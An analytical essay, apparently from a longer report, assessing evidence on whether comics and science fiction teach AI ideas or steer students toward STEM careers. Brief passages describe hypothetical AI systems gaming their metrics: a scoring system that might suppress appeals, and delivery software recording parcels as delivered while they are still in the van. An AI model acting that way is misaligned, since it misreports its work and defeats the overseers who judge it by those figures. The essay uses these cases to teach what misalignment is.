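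After 15 to 20 minutes of reading, the two groups were equally knowledgeable about viruses, thought them equally important, and were equally interested in studying them. With more than 430 pupils in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, so any advantage for either version was probably small. But the study did not measure how much pupils learned from either version, because it did not test them beforehand and had no comparison group that read neither.

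The only clear difference was whether pupils wanted to read more. Spiegel and colleagues describe comic readers as almost five times more likely to want to, but their figure (4.82) is an odds ratio. If 20% of essay readers wanted to read more, that ratio would mean about 55% of comic readers did, which is less than three times as many. The gap was widest among pupils who did not think of themselves as good at science or interested in it. Those who read a comic were about as keen to continue as the most scientifically minded pupils who read an essay.

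This result is weaker than it sounds because the two groups answered different questions. Comic readers said whether they would like to read more comics about viruses, and essay readers whether they would like to read more essays. Many teenagers would prefer a comic to an essay on any subject, and would have said so before the experiment. The two groups scored equally on interest in viruses, which suggests that the comic made the reading more attractive but not the subject. Wanting to read another comic is also weak evidence that a pupil will choose a scientific career.

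The nanotechnology study has a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues report that more comic readers wanted to learn about nanotechnology from comics than booklet readers wanted to learn about it from text. They also found that enjoyment of learning science rose among comic readers and fell among booklet readers, which is better evidence because that question did not name the medium.

It is less clear how Lin and colleagues assigned readers to the comic or the booklet. They call their design quasi-experimental, which usually means the assignment was not random, but Yi describes it as random. They also recruited more than 300 adults but analysed only the 194 who completed the questionnaires. If people who disliked the comic were more likely to drop out than people who disliked the booklet, the remaining responses would make the comic look more enjoyable than it was.

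Comics may have an advantage when readers find the text hard. In a 1996 trial that Yi summarises, patients with cuts went home from hospital with instructions, either with or without cartoons. Those given cartoons understood the instructions better, and the benefit was greater among less educated patients. The samples in the four main studies were mostly university students and fluent teenage readers, whom comics may help least.

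### Pooling the classroom trials

The most favorable estimate of how much comics help pupils comes from a meta-analysis by Topkaya and colleagues. Across 43 comparisons from 17 publications, lessons with comics raised achievement by 0.71 standard deviations (SD). Twenty comparisons showed a similar improvement in attitudes, 0.70 SD. These are large effects in education. An improvement of 0.71 SD would put the average pupil taught with comics above about 76% of pupils taught without them.

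The average combines very different results:

| Comparisons | Number | Advantage of comics in achievement (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0.71 |
| Science | 7 | 0.28 |
| Foreign languages | 27 | 0.42 |
| Social sciences | 9 | 2.00 |
| University students | 5 | −0.01 |
| Small samples | 8 | 1.51 |
| Medium samples | 23 | 0.69 |
| Large samples | 12 | 0.33 |

In science, the subject closest to AI, the effect of comics is well under half the average, and at university it is zero. The figure for social sciences is hard to believe, since it would put a typical pupil taught with comics above 98% of those taught without them, and few changes to teaching have such a large effect.

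The sample-size figures are also a reason to distrust the average. If comics worked equally well everywhere, large and small studies should find similar effects, with more scatter among the small ones. A gap this wide suggests that researchers or journals left disappointing results from small studies unpublished. Topkaya and colleagues calculate that it would take 4,353 further studies to make the average non-significant, and conclude that publication bias had no influence. That calculation assumes the missing studies found no effect on average, so it can greatly overstate how secure a result is. It also cannot distinguish a true effect of 0.71 from one of 0.2.

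Novelty may explain some of the rest. The shortest programmes had an average effect of 1.78 SD, while the two groups of longest programmes had effects close to zero. Pupils may work harder for a few weeks because a comic is a change from the usual lesson. Comics were also compared with traditional teaching, not with a text containing the same facts, so a teacher who prepared special materials for one class may have taught that class better in other ways.

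Individual trials often have the same problems. In a trial published by Şahan and a co-author in 2025, eighth-graders who used educational comics in science scored higher than a control group. A trial with only 63 pupils can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so any significant result is probably an overestimate.

Pagkratidou, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from comics versus non-comics material in education*, planned a stricter meta-analysis that would compare comics only with text and separate science and mathematics from other subjects. They see no consensus so far. One study they cite found that patients understood and remembered health instructions better from a comic, while another found that animated videos improved children's storytelling more than comics did. They also note that "comics in education" can mean either using panels to explain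 a subject or studying a published comic, such as Art Spiegelman's *Maus* in a history lesson, so an average over both is a poor guide to whether a comic can explain machine learning.

*Can Reading a Comic Help You Learn*, a systematic review under way in 2026, has identified 230 relevant studies. The number published each year rose from 14 in 2022 to 25 in 2025.

### Mathematics

Evidence on mathematics is thinner. Topkaya and colleagues' meta-analysis has no separate figure for it. *Mathematical Comics in Mathematics Education* (Villarreal-Calderón, Rivera-López and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published between 2015 and 2024 and concluded that comics are valuable and versatile teaching tools. The review was qualitative and did not calculate an average effect. It also found that few teachers use such comics.

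Some of the encouraging results in this field are based on opinions about comics rather than tests of mathematics. In *Expanding Opportunities for Science, Technology, Engineering and Mathematics Subjects Teaching and Learning*, children in their first year of school agreed that comics could attract pupils to science and mathematics, and rated them highly for learning. But children of that age are much less able to judge whether a comic improved their arithmetic than to say reliably whether they enjoyed it.

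Mathematics may also be harder to teach this way, because people learn it largely by solving problems, while a story encourages them to keep reading. Natural Math's *AL, Logical*, a graphic novel planned for autumn 2026, tries to address this by having its heroine work out puzzles in a haunted house. Alice, known as AL, does not consider herself a "math person" but finds her curiosity useful there. The art teacher and his mathematician father who wrote the book say people can read it for the story and solve the puzzles later. One test reader enjoyed stopping to solve them alongside AL. Two teenagers read the whole draft in one sitting, which is a good sign for a novel but does not involve much practice at mathematics.

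### Comics about AI

Comics that explain AI contain less about human extinction than their subject might suggest. *Dream Machine*, by the Indian comics artist Appupen and the French physicist and entrepreneur Laurent Daudet, follows Hugo, a former academic who must decide whether to sell his AI company to a multinational corporation. He asks friends and colleagues how the technology works and where it is going. A Strange Horizons reviewer who works in technology estimated that at least 80% of the book is explanation, and found it informative for beginners but wordy, with pictures that faded into the background. If the drawings only show people talking, they probably add little to what readers learn.

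Hugo refuses to sell because he fears what the corporation would do with his technology, so the main plot is about misuse. Catastrophe appears only in the final chapter, which gives a page each to several possible outcomes, from Hugo's success to a zombie apocalypse. AI models generated the words and pictures for these pages. Using AI suits the subject, but a paragraph or two cannot explain how an apocalypse would happen, and zombies make it look like a joke.

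In *Meet AI*, Khan asks more directly whether the existential threat is real. The comic also covers why AI models misbehave outside the laboratory, the gap between media coverage and research, and the field's "gold rush mentality". The material on media coverage and the gold rush invites readers to consider whether the threat is partly hype, but the material on misbehaving models could lead them to the opposite conclusion.

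Two projects for schools concentrate on nearer-term problems than extinction. In *KAI AND WAT*, from the University of Granada, a boy about to start university has a digital health assistant called WAT. DaSCI's *KAI AND WAT* (2025) announces 12 chapters, each with an explanatory text and a lesson plan. It lists the questions they raise, such as how to avoid bias and who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes, but does not include extinction. In the first lesson, which Huertas Rosales describes, pupils spend 45 minutes discussing what they already know about AI and whether it helps or harms people. This is a sensible start, because the teacher can find out whether pupils picture AI as the Terminator before explaining anything else.

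George Gadanidis of Western University in Canada and Janette Hughes of Ontario Tech University have also created graphic stories about AI. In one, *Meehaneeto*, a girl discovers her civilisation's long-lost technology, and its return changes her society. The plot nearly reverses that of *Erewhon*, in which a society has given up its machines. According to Western University's *Stories help students understand AI’s impact*, Gadanidis wants students to ask how they could control technology "rather than the other way around". The learning materials at the end of the story concern data collection, privacy and democracy, not machine rule.

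Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, an illustrated web series with comic panels, covers misalignment at much greater length. Case presents the arguments behind Williamson's humanoids and Omohundro's drives without using a hostile robot.

### A comic about a system with the wrong goal

*Black Box*, the comic Yi made for the Leiden thesis, is about a government that uses AI to give every citizen a score. An elderly man has four chemotherapy sessions a month. The system labels him a "medical resource abuser", his score collapses, and he loses his right to treatment. A journalist, Astraea, tries to appeal for him and learns from the system that only 12% of similar appeals succeed. Her own score then falls. Minerva, a former engineer on the project, explains that the system relies too heavily on 20-year-old records of health insurance fraud.

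Yi presents this as a story about bias and the abuse of power, but it also illustrates misalignment. The government wants to catch people who cheat the health service. The system cannot observe cheating directly, so it looks for behaviour that accompanied cheating in the old records, such as very frequent treatment.

Suppose that 20 years ago, 100 patients out of 10,000 had treatment at least four times a month, and 80 of them were cheats. A rule that penalised everyone in this group would have been right four times out of five. Since then, more cancer patients have begun frequent treatment, so the rule now covers 280 patients, of whom still only 80 are cheats. The system catches as many cheats as before, so officials who count only the cheats it catches think it works just as well, but 200 of the 280 people it punishes are ill.

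The developers left the welfare of the sick out of the goal, much as Sledge left human freedom out of his directive to the humanoids. A system better at finding frequent patients would only punish more of them.

Readers can draw a second lesson from the appeals in *Black Box*. If people learn that appeals nearly always fail, fewer will appeal, officials will see fewer complaints, and the system will seem to make fewer mistakes. This resembles the machine that reduces reported crime by cutting the telephone lines to police stations, except that nothing in *Black Box* suggests the system discourages appeals on purpose.

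Yi's story differs from one about existential risk because the system in *Black Box* does not resist correction. People in power know about its faults and keep using it. After Astraea publishes the truth, the government passes laws requiring that the scoring method be disclosed and that humans hear appeals. A more dangerous system would work out for itself that successful appeals lower its measured performance, and would start to prevent them. It would also need to be far more capable than a scoring program.

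Astraea's closing speech draws readers' attention away from misalignment. She says the real AI crisis lies "not in technological flaws" but in powerful people who exploit them. A reader who accepts this would watch the officials and might pay too little attention to the system's goals, though either could have harmed the man with cancer.

### The Leiden readers

Yi put *Black Box* in an online questionnaire and advertised it for a week on LinkedIn, Reddit, Facebook and WeChat. Participants rated seven statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree), read the comic, and rated the same statements again. Of the 50 people who finished, 64% were in their twenties, more than 80% were at master's level or above, and 15 had a background in computer science.

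Yi used agreement with three of the statements as a measure of knowledge. The average score rose from 3.81 to 3.89, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 26% of the time. Twenty-three people scored higher the second time, 16 scored lower and 11 scored the same.

The true average change plausibly lies between a fall of 0.06 points and a rise of 0.22. With 50 people whose answers varied this much, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 points or more, a little over a third of a standard deviation. It therefore rules out a large average improvement among similar readers, but not a modest effect like those stories usually have.

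The statements were also a poor test of knowledge. One was that AI can be used in the judicial field. A reader who finished this frightening comic believing that courts should not use AI might disagree more than before and so score lower. Another was that algorithms may be biased and unfair. The share of readers who strongly agreed rose from 32% to 40%, but the neutral share also rose, from 2% to 14%, which is strange after a story about a biased algorithm.

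The clearest gain was on the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reaches its decisions. Strong agreement rose from 34% to 44%, which Yi says "powerfully demonstrates" that the comic communicated the idea. But in a sample of 50, that rise is only five people. The questionnaire item was also just the problem's name and a description in brackets, not a complete statement, so it is unclear what people were agreeing with.

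The other four statements measured attitudes:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make the justice system more efficient and fair | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| AI in social governance has more advantages than disadvantages | 3.02 | 2.90 |
| I would accept more AI-assisted decisions in daily life | 3.22 | 3.08 |
| The risk may also lie in how people use or abuse AI | 4.48 | 4.44 |

Yi concludes that the comic made readers more cautious and critical. The first three averages moved that way, but only slightly, and the thesis reports no significance tests for them. On the first statement, agreement and disagreement both fell while neutral answers rose from 26% to 42%, which is more like uncertainty than caution. The comic could teach its main message to very few readers, because 96% already agreed that the risk may lie in how people use AI.

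Participants nevertheless tended to agree that they now knew more about the risks of AI (an average of 3.84 on the same five-point scale) and that they wanted to know more (3.82). The knowledge scores give these answers little support, and people who volunteer to help a student may be especially polite in their responses.

The thesis also claims that the comic worked best for readers with weaker English and for those with no background in computer science or law. The 12 readers with the weakest English improved by 0.16 points, compared with 0.07 for advanced speakers, while the five native speakers' scores fell by 0.07. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the three groups add up to 51 people in a sample of 50. Readers who start with the lowest scores also tend to score a little higher the second time, even if they have learned nothing.

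The main problem is that every participant read *Black Box*, so any change could have come from answering the same questions twice or from thinking about AI for a few minutes. A larger sample would not have solved this. Yi acknowledges the lack of a comparison group and attributes it to limited time and resources. The 50 participants also do not include anyone who gave up partway through. Some participants told Yi that the comic had too much text, and people who felt this most strongly may have been the most likely to quit.

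The thesis does provide a finished comic and a record of what to change. Yi suggests replacing some of the long explanations with drawings of an algorithm learning from biased data, which fits the evidence that pictures help most when they organise information. Researchers could then copy the design of the virus study, giving some people the revised comic and others an essay with the same facts.

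They would also need better questions. Someone who understands misalignment should be able to predict what will go wrong in a case the comic never mentions. Researchers could describe a delivery company that rewards its software for the share of parcels that arrive on time, and ask what the software might do. Good answers would include refusing distant addresses, promising very late delivery dates, and recording parcels as delivered while they are still in the van.

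## Do science fiction and comics lead people to study STEM subjects?

People who make science comics often hope that some of their readers will become scientists. Three doctoral students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison founded JKX Comics in 2015. Their first comic is about a virus that goes to a nightclub inside a human cell. Plantz reports in *The superheroes in these comics were inspired by real scientists* that the team wants to "inspire the next generation to pursue STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). This is a much more ambitious aim than matching plain text as a way to teach.

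A pupil may enjoy a lesson on black holes because it includes a film. She may then become more interested in astronomy, want to study physics, and eventually take a physics degree. The later steps also depend on her marks, her family's money and the jobs she expects to find, so the film could have no effect on what she studies. Researchers can easily measure enjoyment the same afternoon, but enrolment and careers take years to observe, and far fewer researchers have tried to do so.

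### Films in science lessons

Students usually say they like science fiction in class. Laprise and Winrich (2010), in *The Impact of Science Fiction Films on Student Interest in Science*, had university students who were not majoring in science watch films and criticise their scientific accuracy. Students in three courses reported that this increased their interest in science and their understanding of it. They could judge whether they enjoyed the exercise, but not whether they would have learned as much from a different one. Greater interest after a class also doesn't mean that students will change degree. When Spiegel and colleagues compared comics with essays, the comics did not make teenagers any keener to study viruses.

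Without such criticism, a film can leave pupils with wrong ideas. In *The Impact of Science Fiction Film on Student Understanding of Science*, Barnett, Wagner and colleagues studied 82 American eighth-graders who had just finished four weeks of lessons on the Earth. Their teacher showed *The Core*, in which the Earth's magnetic field fails, to three classes, while the other two finished their coursework. Afterwards, 94% of the pupils who had not seen the film knew that the centre of the Earth is solid, compared with 64% of those who had.

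In interviews two weeks later, the pupils who had seen *The Core* were better at explaining what causes the magnetic field (3.9 out of 4, against 3.0) but worse at explaining what it does (2.3 against 3.5). A scene in the film helps explain both results. The hero, a geophysicist, correctly describes the Earth's layers using a peach, then burns the peach with a makeshift flamethrower to show what microwaves from the Sun would do if the field vanished. The real field deflects charged particles and does not stop microwaves. Pupils believed the part about microwaves largely because the hero had been right about the layers, and one said that the hero "seemed to really know what he was talking about".

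The test scores are weaker evidence than they look. Barnett and colleagues do not report randomly choosing which classes saw the film. There are ten ways to pick two classes out of five, so the two that missed the film would be the best two about one time in ten even if the film had no effect. The groups also differed noticeably on only a few of the test's 19 questions. The interviews are more convincing, because the idea about microwaves came from the film, and 19 of 22 pupils referred to the film when explaining the magnetic field.

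*The Core* may have made pupils more interested in geology as well as more confused about it, but Barnett and colleagues did not measure interest. Their explanation for the confusion may also apply to films about AI. If a film's expert correctly explains how developers train a model, viewers may be more likely to believe the same expert's claim that the model wants revenge.

### From interest to intention

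BioEd Online describes a survey of girls and women aged 11 to 24 in which a third had considered a STEM career but only a quarter intended to pursue one. Nearly 83% said it was important to them to see female STEM characters on screen. This is good evidence that they want to see such characters, but not that seeing them would change their career plans.

The largest study to connect science fiction with career plans is Dabney, Tai and colleagues (2011), *Out-of-School Time Science Activities and Their Association with Career Interest in STEM*. It surveyed 6,556 students at 34 American universities, recruiting them in introductory English courses so that the sample would include people with no interest in science. Students reported which careers interested them and how often before university they had gone to science clubs, entered competitions, or read or watched science or science fiction.

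Students who had read or watched such material at least a few times a year had 1.33 times the odds of wanting a STEM career, after adjustment for sex, family background, and their marks and interest in science and mathematics at ages 11 to 14. At that ratio, if 20% of the other students wanted such a career, 25% of the readers and viewers would. The odds ratio was 1.5 for clubs and competitions, 1.9 for early interest in mathematics, and 4.5 for being male.

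Even the extra five points may have little to do with fiction. People who read or watched science fiction usually read or watched factual science too (a correlation of 0.66), so Dabney and colleagues combined the two into one measure. A student who loved wildlife documentaries but never read novels counts the same as a devoted reader of Asimov. The adjustment for early interest also relies on what students remembered years later, and a student who has chosen physics may remember liking science more than she did.

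Dabney and colleagues suggest that English teachers could assign more science fiction so that more students choose STEM careers. But their result concerns people who chose science fiction in their spare time, and a pupil who has to read *Dune* for homework may react differently.

### What scientists say about themselves

Scientists often credit science fiction with their choice of career. At Britain's National Astronomy Meeting in July 2022, Elizabeth Stanway, an astrophysicist at the University of Warwick, invited people to place a sticker on a chart. One axis ran from loathing science fiction to loving it, and the other from "indifferent" to "influenced". *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) reports that 93% of the 239 stickers were on the side for people who like science fiction, and 69% were on the side for people it had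 influenced.

The question was whether science fiction had influenced people's "career or life choices", so the 69% may include astronomers for whom it influenced only how they spend their free time. The poster was about science fiction, so it probably attracted fans. Of the 643 people who attended in person, 404 left no sticker. If science fiction had influenced none of those 404, the share would fall from 69% to about 26%. Stanway thinks most of them didn't notice the poster, which was one of 180. This is plausible, so the true figure is probably well above that minimum.

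Some astronomers had already told Stanway that their interest in science came before their interest in science fiction. In an earlier survey of her own department, 29 of 36 people were fans of science fiction or had been inspired by it. But several said the Moon landings or factual programmes such as Carl Sagan's *Cosmos* had affected them more, and one said science fiction revived the wonder they had felt at age five when reading about the planets.

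Stanway calls the results strong statistical evidence that science fiction influences people to become astronomers. The results can't show this, because she asked only people who had become astronomers. For example, a group of 10,000 school leavers might include 100 who become astronomers, 93 of them science fiction fans. To tell whether fans were more likely than others to become astronomers, we would also need to know how many of the 10,000 were fans.

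| | If 9,300 of the school leavers are fans | If 5,000 are fans |
|---|---|---|
| Fans who become astronomers | 93 of 9,300 (1.0%) | 93 of 5,000 (1.9%) |
| Others who become astronomers | 7 of 700 (1.0%) | 7 of 5,000 (0.14%) |
| Fans among the astronomers | 93% | 93% |

Fans are as likely as non-fans to become astronomers in the first case, and about 13 times as likely in the second. A survey of astronomers would have the same result in both cases, because it leaves out the thousands of fans who went into other careers.

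Stanway argues from science fiction's 10–20% share of box office revenue that the public is much less keen on the genre than astronomers are. But people who enjoy science fiction also pay to see comedies and thrillers, so the genre's share of revenue could be far below the share of people who like it. Even if astronomers do like science fiction more, it may not have led them to their subject, because a love of the night sky could draw a child to both *Star Trek* and astronomy.

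A survey that included fans in other jobs found much less influence. Lindy Orthia's 2019 study covered 575 people who answered an online invitation for people interested in both science and the television series *Doctor Who*. According to Stanway's summary, 69% had a science degree but only 35% had a science-related job, and between 75% and 78% said the series had not affected their education or career. These answers are still self-reported, and followers of a science news page are hardly typical fans, but the result suggests that a survey of successful scientists can greatly exaggerate science fiction's influence.

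For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature plays a part, including choice of career, choice of research topic and thinking about ethics. Twenty interviews can show that these influences are possible, but not how common they are. The distinction between career and topic is useful because a novel might lead someone who would have become a programmer anyway to work on safety, which counts of computing students would not show.

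### The Scully effect

The idea that *The X-Files* led women into science is named after Dana Scully, the show's sceptical doctor and FBI agent. The usual evidence for it is a survey published in the Geena Davis Institute's *The "Scully Effect"* (2018). The institute, which studies how women appear on screen, worked with the research arm of an advertising agency and with 21st Century Fox, whose network broadcast the series. MediaVillage's *The Scully Effect* reports that a senior vice president at Fox initiated the research. The published report lists no independent funder, and new episodes were airing during the survey.

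The researchers surveyed 2,021 American women aged 25 or over from an opt-in online panel. They recruited extra viewers of the series and women in STEM, then weighted the answers to compensate. They compared women who had seen at least eight episodes with those who had seen fewer or none.

| | Eight or more episodes | Fewer or none |
|---|---|---|
| Had considered working in STEM | 40% | 28% |
| Had studied a STEM subject | 28% | 22% |
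| Had worked in STEM | 24% | 16% |

The researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (0.10 instead of the usual 0.05), but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large in a sample of this size. Self-selection could easily explain them, because a woman who already likes science has more reason to watch a series about a scientist. The report does not adjust for earlier interest, education or income. Its threshold for regular viewing is also low, at eight episodes of a series that had run to more than 200, so it includes someone who watched for only two months in 1995.

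The weighting is also hard to follow. The researchers justify recruiting extra women in STEM by estimating that only about 1% of American women work in a STEM profession, yet even among the lighter viewers, 16% had worked in STEM. The 16% may be higher partly because it includes former workers and uses a broader definition of STEM, but the difference is too large to rely on either percentage as an estimate for American women in general.

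The report does not include a simple check based on age. *The X-Files* began in September 1993, and 71% of the women surveyed were 40 or older in 2018. Those who were 47 or older were at least 22 when Scully first appeared, so most of those who went to university had probably already chosen their subject. If regular viewers in this age group were also more likely to have studied STEM, Scully could hardly be the reason. It would be much better evidence for the effect if regular viewers were more likely to have studied STEM only among women who were schoolgirls in the 1990s.

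Half of the women who knew of Scully said she had increased their interest in STEM, but regular viewers were only six percentage points more likely to have studied it. Even if the series caused that whole gap, most of the women whose interest increased did not change what they studied because of it.

There is even less evidence for a similar claim about *Star Trek*. Stanway cites an assertion that the original series, broadcast from 1966 to 1969, helped to double the number of women starting science and engineering courses between 1970 and 1974. The women's movement was also growing in those years, and in 1972 Congress banned sex discrimination in federally funded education programmes.

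### A film that kept girls in school

A randomised experiment in Uganda shows that a single film can affect young people's education for years, although the film was not science fiction. For *Role models in movies*, Riley (2021) took 1,500 secondary school students in Kampala to the cinema shortly before their national exams. At the door, an assistant blindly drew each student a ticket from a bag, for either *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of a girl from a Kampala slum who becomes a chess champion, or *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, a fantasy about children with paranormal powers.

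Among the younger students, who sat their exams about a week later, 85% of those who saw *Queen of Katwe* passed mathematics, compared with 73% of those who did not. The film mainly helped students who had done badly in a practice exam. Two years later, about 32% of the girls who had seen it sat the final school exam, compared with 21% of those who had not. Among the older students, girls who had seen the film were about 50% more likely to be admitted to university, though Riley considers that result only suggestive.

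Riley could not detect any effect on whether students later chose mathematics. The older students had registered for their subjects before they saw the film. Of the roughly 730 younger ones, only 221 reached the final exam, so a comparison of their choices could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.38 standard deviations. The film had also changed which girls stayed in school, so the two groups may no longer have been alike when they chose their subjects.

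*Queen of Katwe* had advantages that few science fiction films share. Its heroine came from the same city as the audience and had to learn to read before she could attend a good school, and students saw the film just before they needed encouragement to revise. A teenager in Ohio has less in common with an FBI agent who investigates aliens than these students had with the heroine. The comparison film was a fantasy adventure, and any encouragement it gave was weaker than that from a realistic story about someone like the viewers.

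A brief search found no randomised or long-term study that followed viewers of science fiction, or readers of science comics, to see what they chose to study. Such research is feasible, as work on other projects shows. Afterschool Alliance's *Afterschool STEM Quarterly Research Review December 2025* (2025) summarises a long-term study of a museum programme whose participants were 3.23 times as likely to pursue a STEM degree as other young people. Participants mentored their peers on the museum floor, and some had paid summer internships, so they got far more encouragement than a two-hour film could provide. They may also have been unusually interested in science when they joined.

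### Jobs and the fall in computing

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026 (Business Standard, *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, 2026), while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Few stories could change enrolment in a subject by as much as 12%. If a hugely popular film led one in ten prospective students to start reading and watching science, and the whole association that Dabney and colleagues found were causal, interest in STEM careers would rise from 20% to 25% among those students and from 20% to 20.5% overall. Even on these very generous assumptions, the number of people who want such careers would rise by 2.5%.

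Press reports attribute much of the fall to AI's effect on jobs. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) links the fall to slower hiring of entry-level software developers, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions "AI-driven uncertainty in tech fields". This explanation is plausible, but enrolment totals do not show why students made their choices. A Clearinghouse researcher told Michigan Public (2026) that both AI and a drop in international students had contributed to the previous year's fall in computing enrolment.

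The fall also follows an exceptional boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped by 17% in a year. Enrollment might have fallen somewhat even without AI, once employers had enough graduates.

Students do not seem to be turning against STEM in general. The National Student Clearinghouse found that engineering and health courses grew in spring 2026 while computing shrank. The previous autumn, it described students as moving towards applied, data-focused and health-related programmes. Worry about programming jobs would produce roughly this pattern, but a fear of technology would probably have hurt engineering too.

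### Would frightening stories put students off AI?

A film about a machine that destroys humanity could make a student avoid a career in AI, or make her want to prevent such a disaster. The evidence on which is more common is indirect. In the 1980s Gerbner, who developed cultivation theory, found in surveys that frequent television viewers were more likely than others to think science dangerous and a scientific career undesirable. That was only an association, and it concerned television as a whole. Tennessee's computing enrolment, however, was still rising in 2024, a year after concern about AI had jumped in national polls. Fear of AI does not seem to have caused an immediate drop in enrolment, though the totals react slowly because they include students who chose their subject years before.

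Some AI safety researchers, however, say that a Harry Potter novel helped draw them into the field, though it contains little about AI. Disliking science fiction can also motivate people. Six stickers on Stanway's chart belonged to astronomers who disliked science fiction but said it had strongly influenced them. Stanway suggests that they may have become curious about the real science because the fictional version annoyed them. Similarly, a student irritated by Skynet could start reading about how AI systems actually fail.

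The same film might deter some students from computing and lead others into safety research. Imagine that 1,000 university students are about to choose computing, and a frightening film puts off 20 of them but persuades five of the others to specialise in safety. Their universities would probably see the 2% fall in computing enrolment as a failure, but a small research field would gain five people. A survey of safety researchers would find only those five, and national enrolment figures would show only the fall.

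An experiment modelled on Riley's could measure the effect on enrolment. Researchers would randomly assign pupils in their last year of school to watch a film about AI catastrophe or an equally exciting film on another subject, then use college records to see what they studied. If 5% would normally choose computing, reliably detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 8,100 pupils in each group. The screenings would cost about $81,000 at Riley's rate of $5 a pupil, plus the researchers' time. The records would also show whether pupils who avoided computing moved to engineering or left STEM altogether. Finding the few who went into safety work would require a follow-up survey some years later, and probably a much larger sample.
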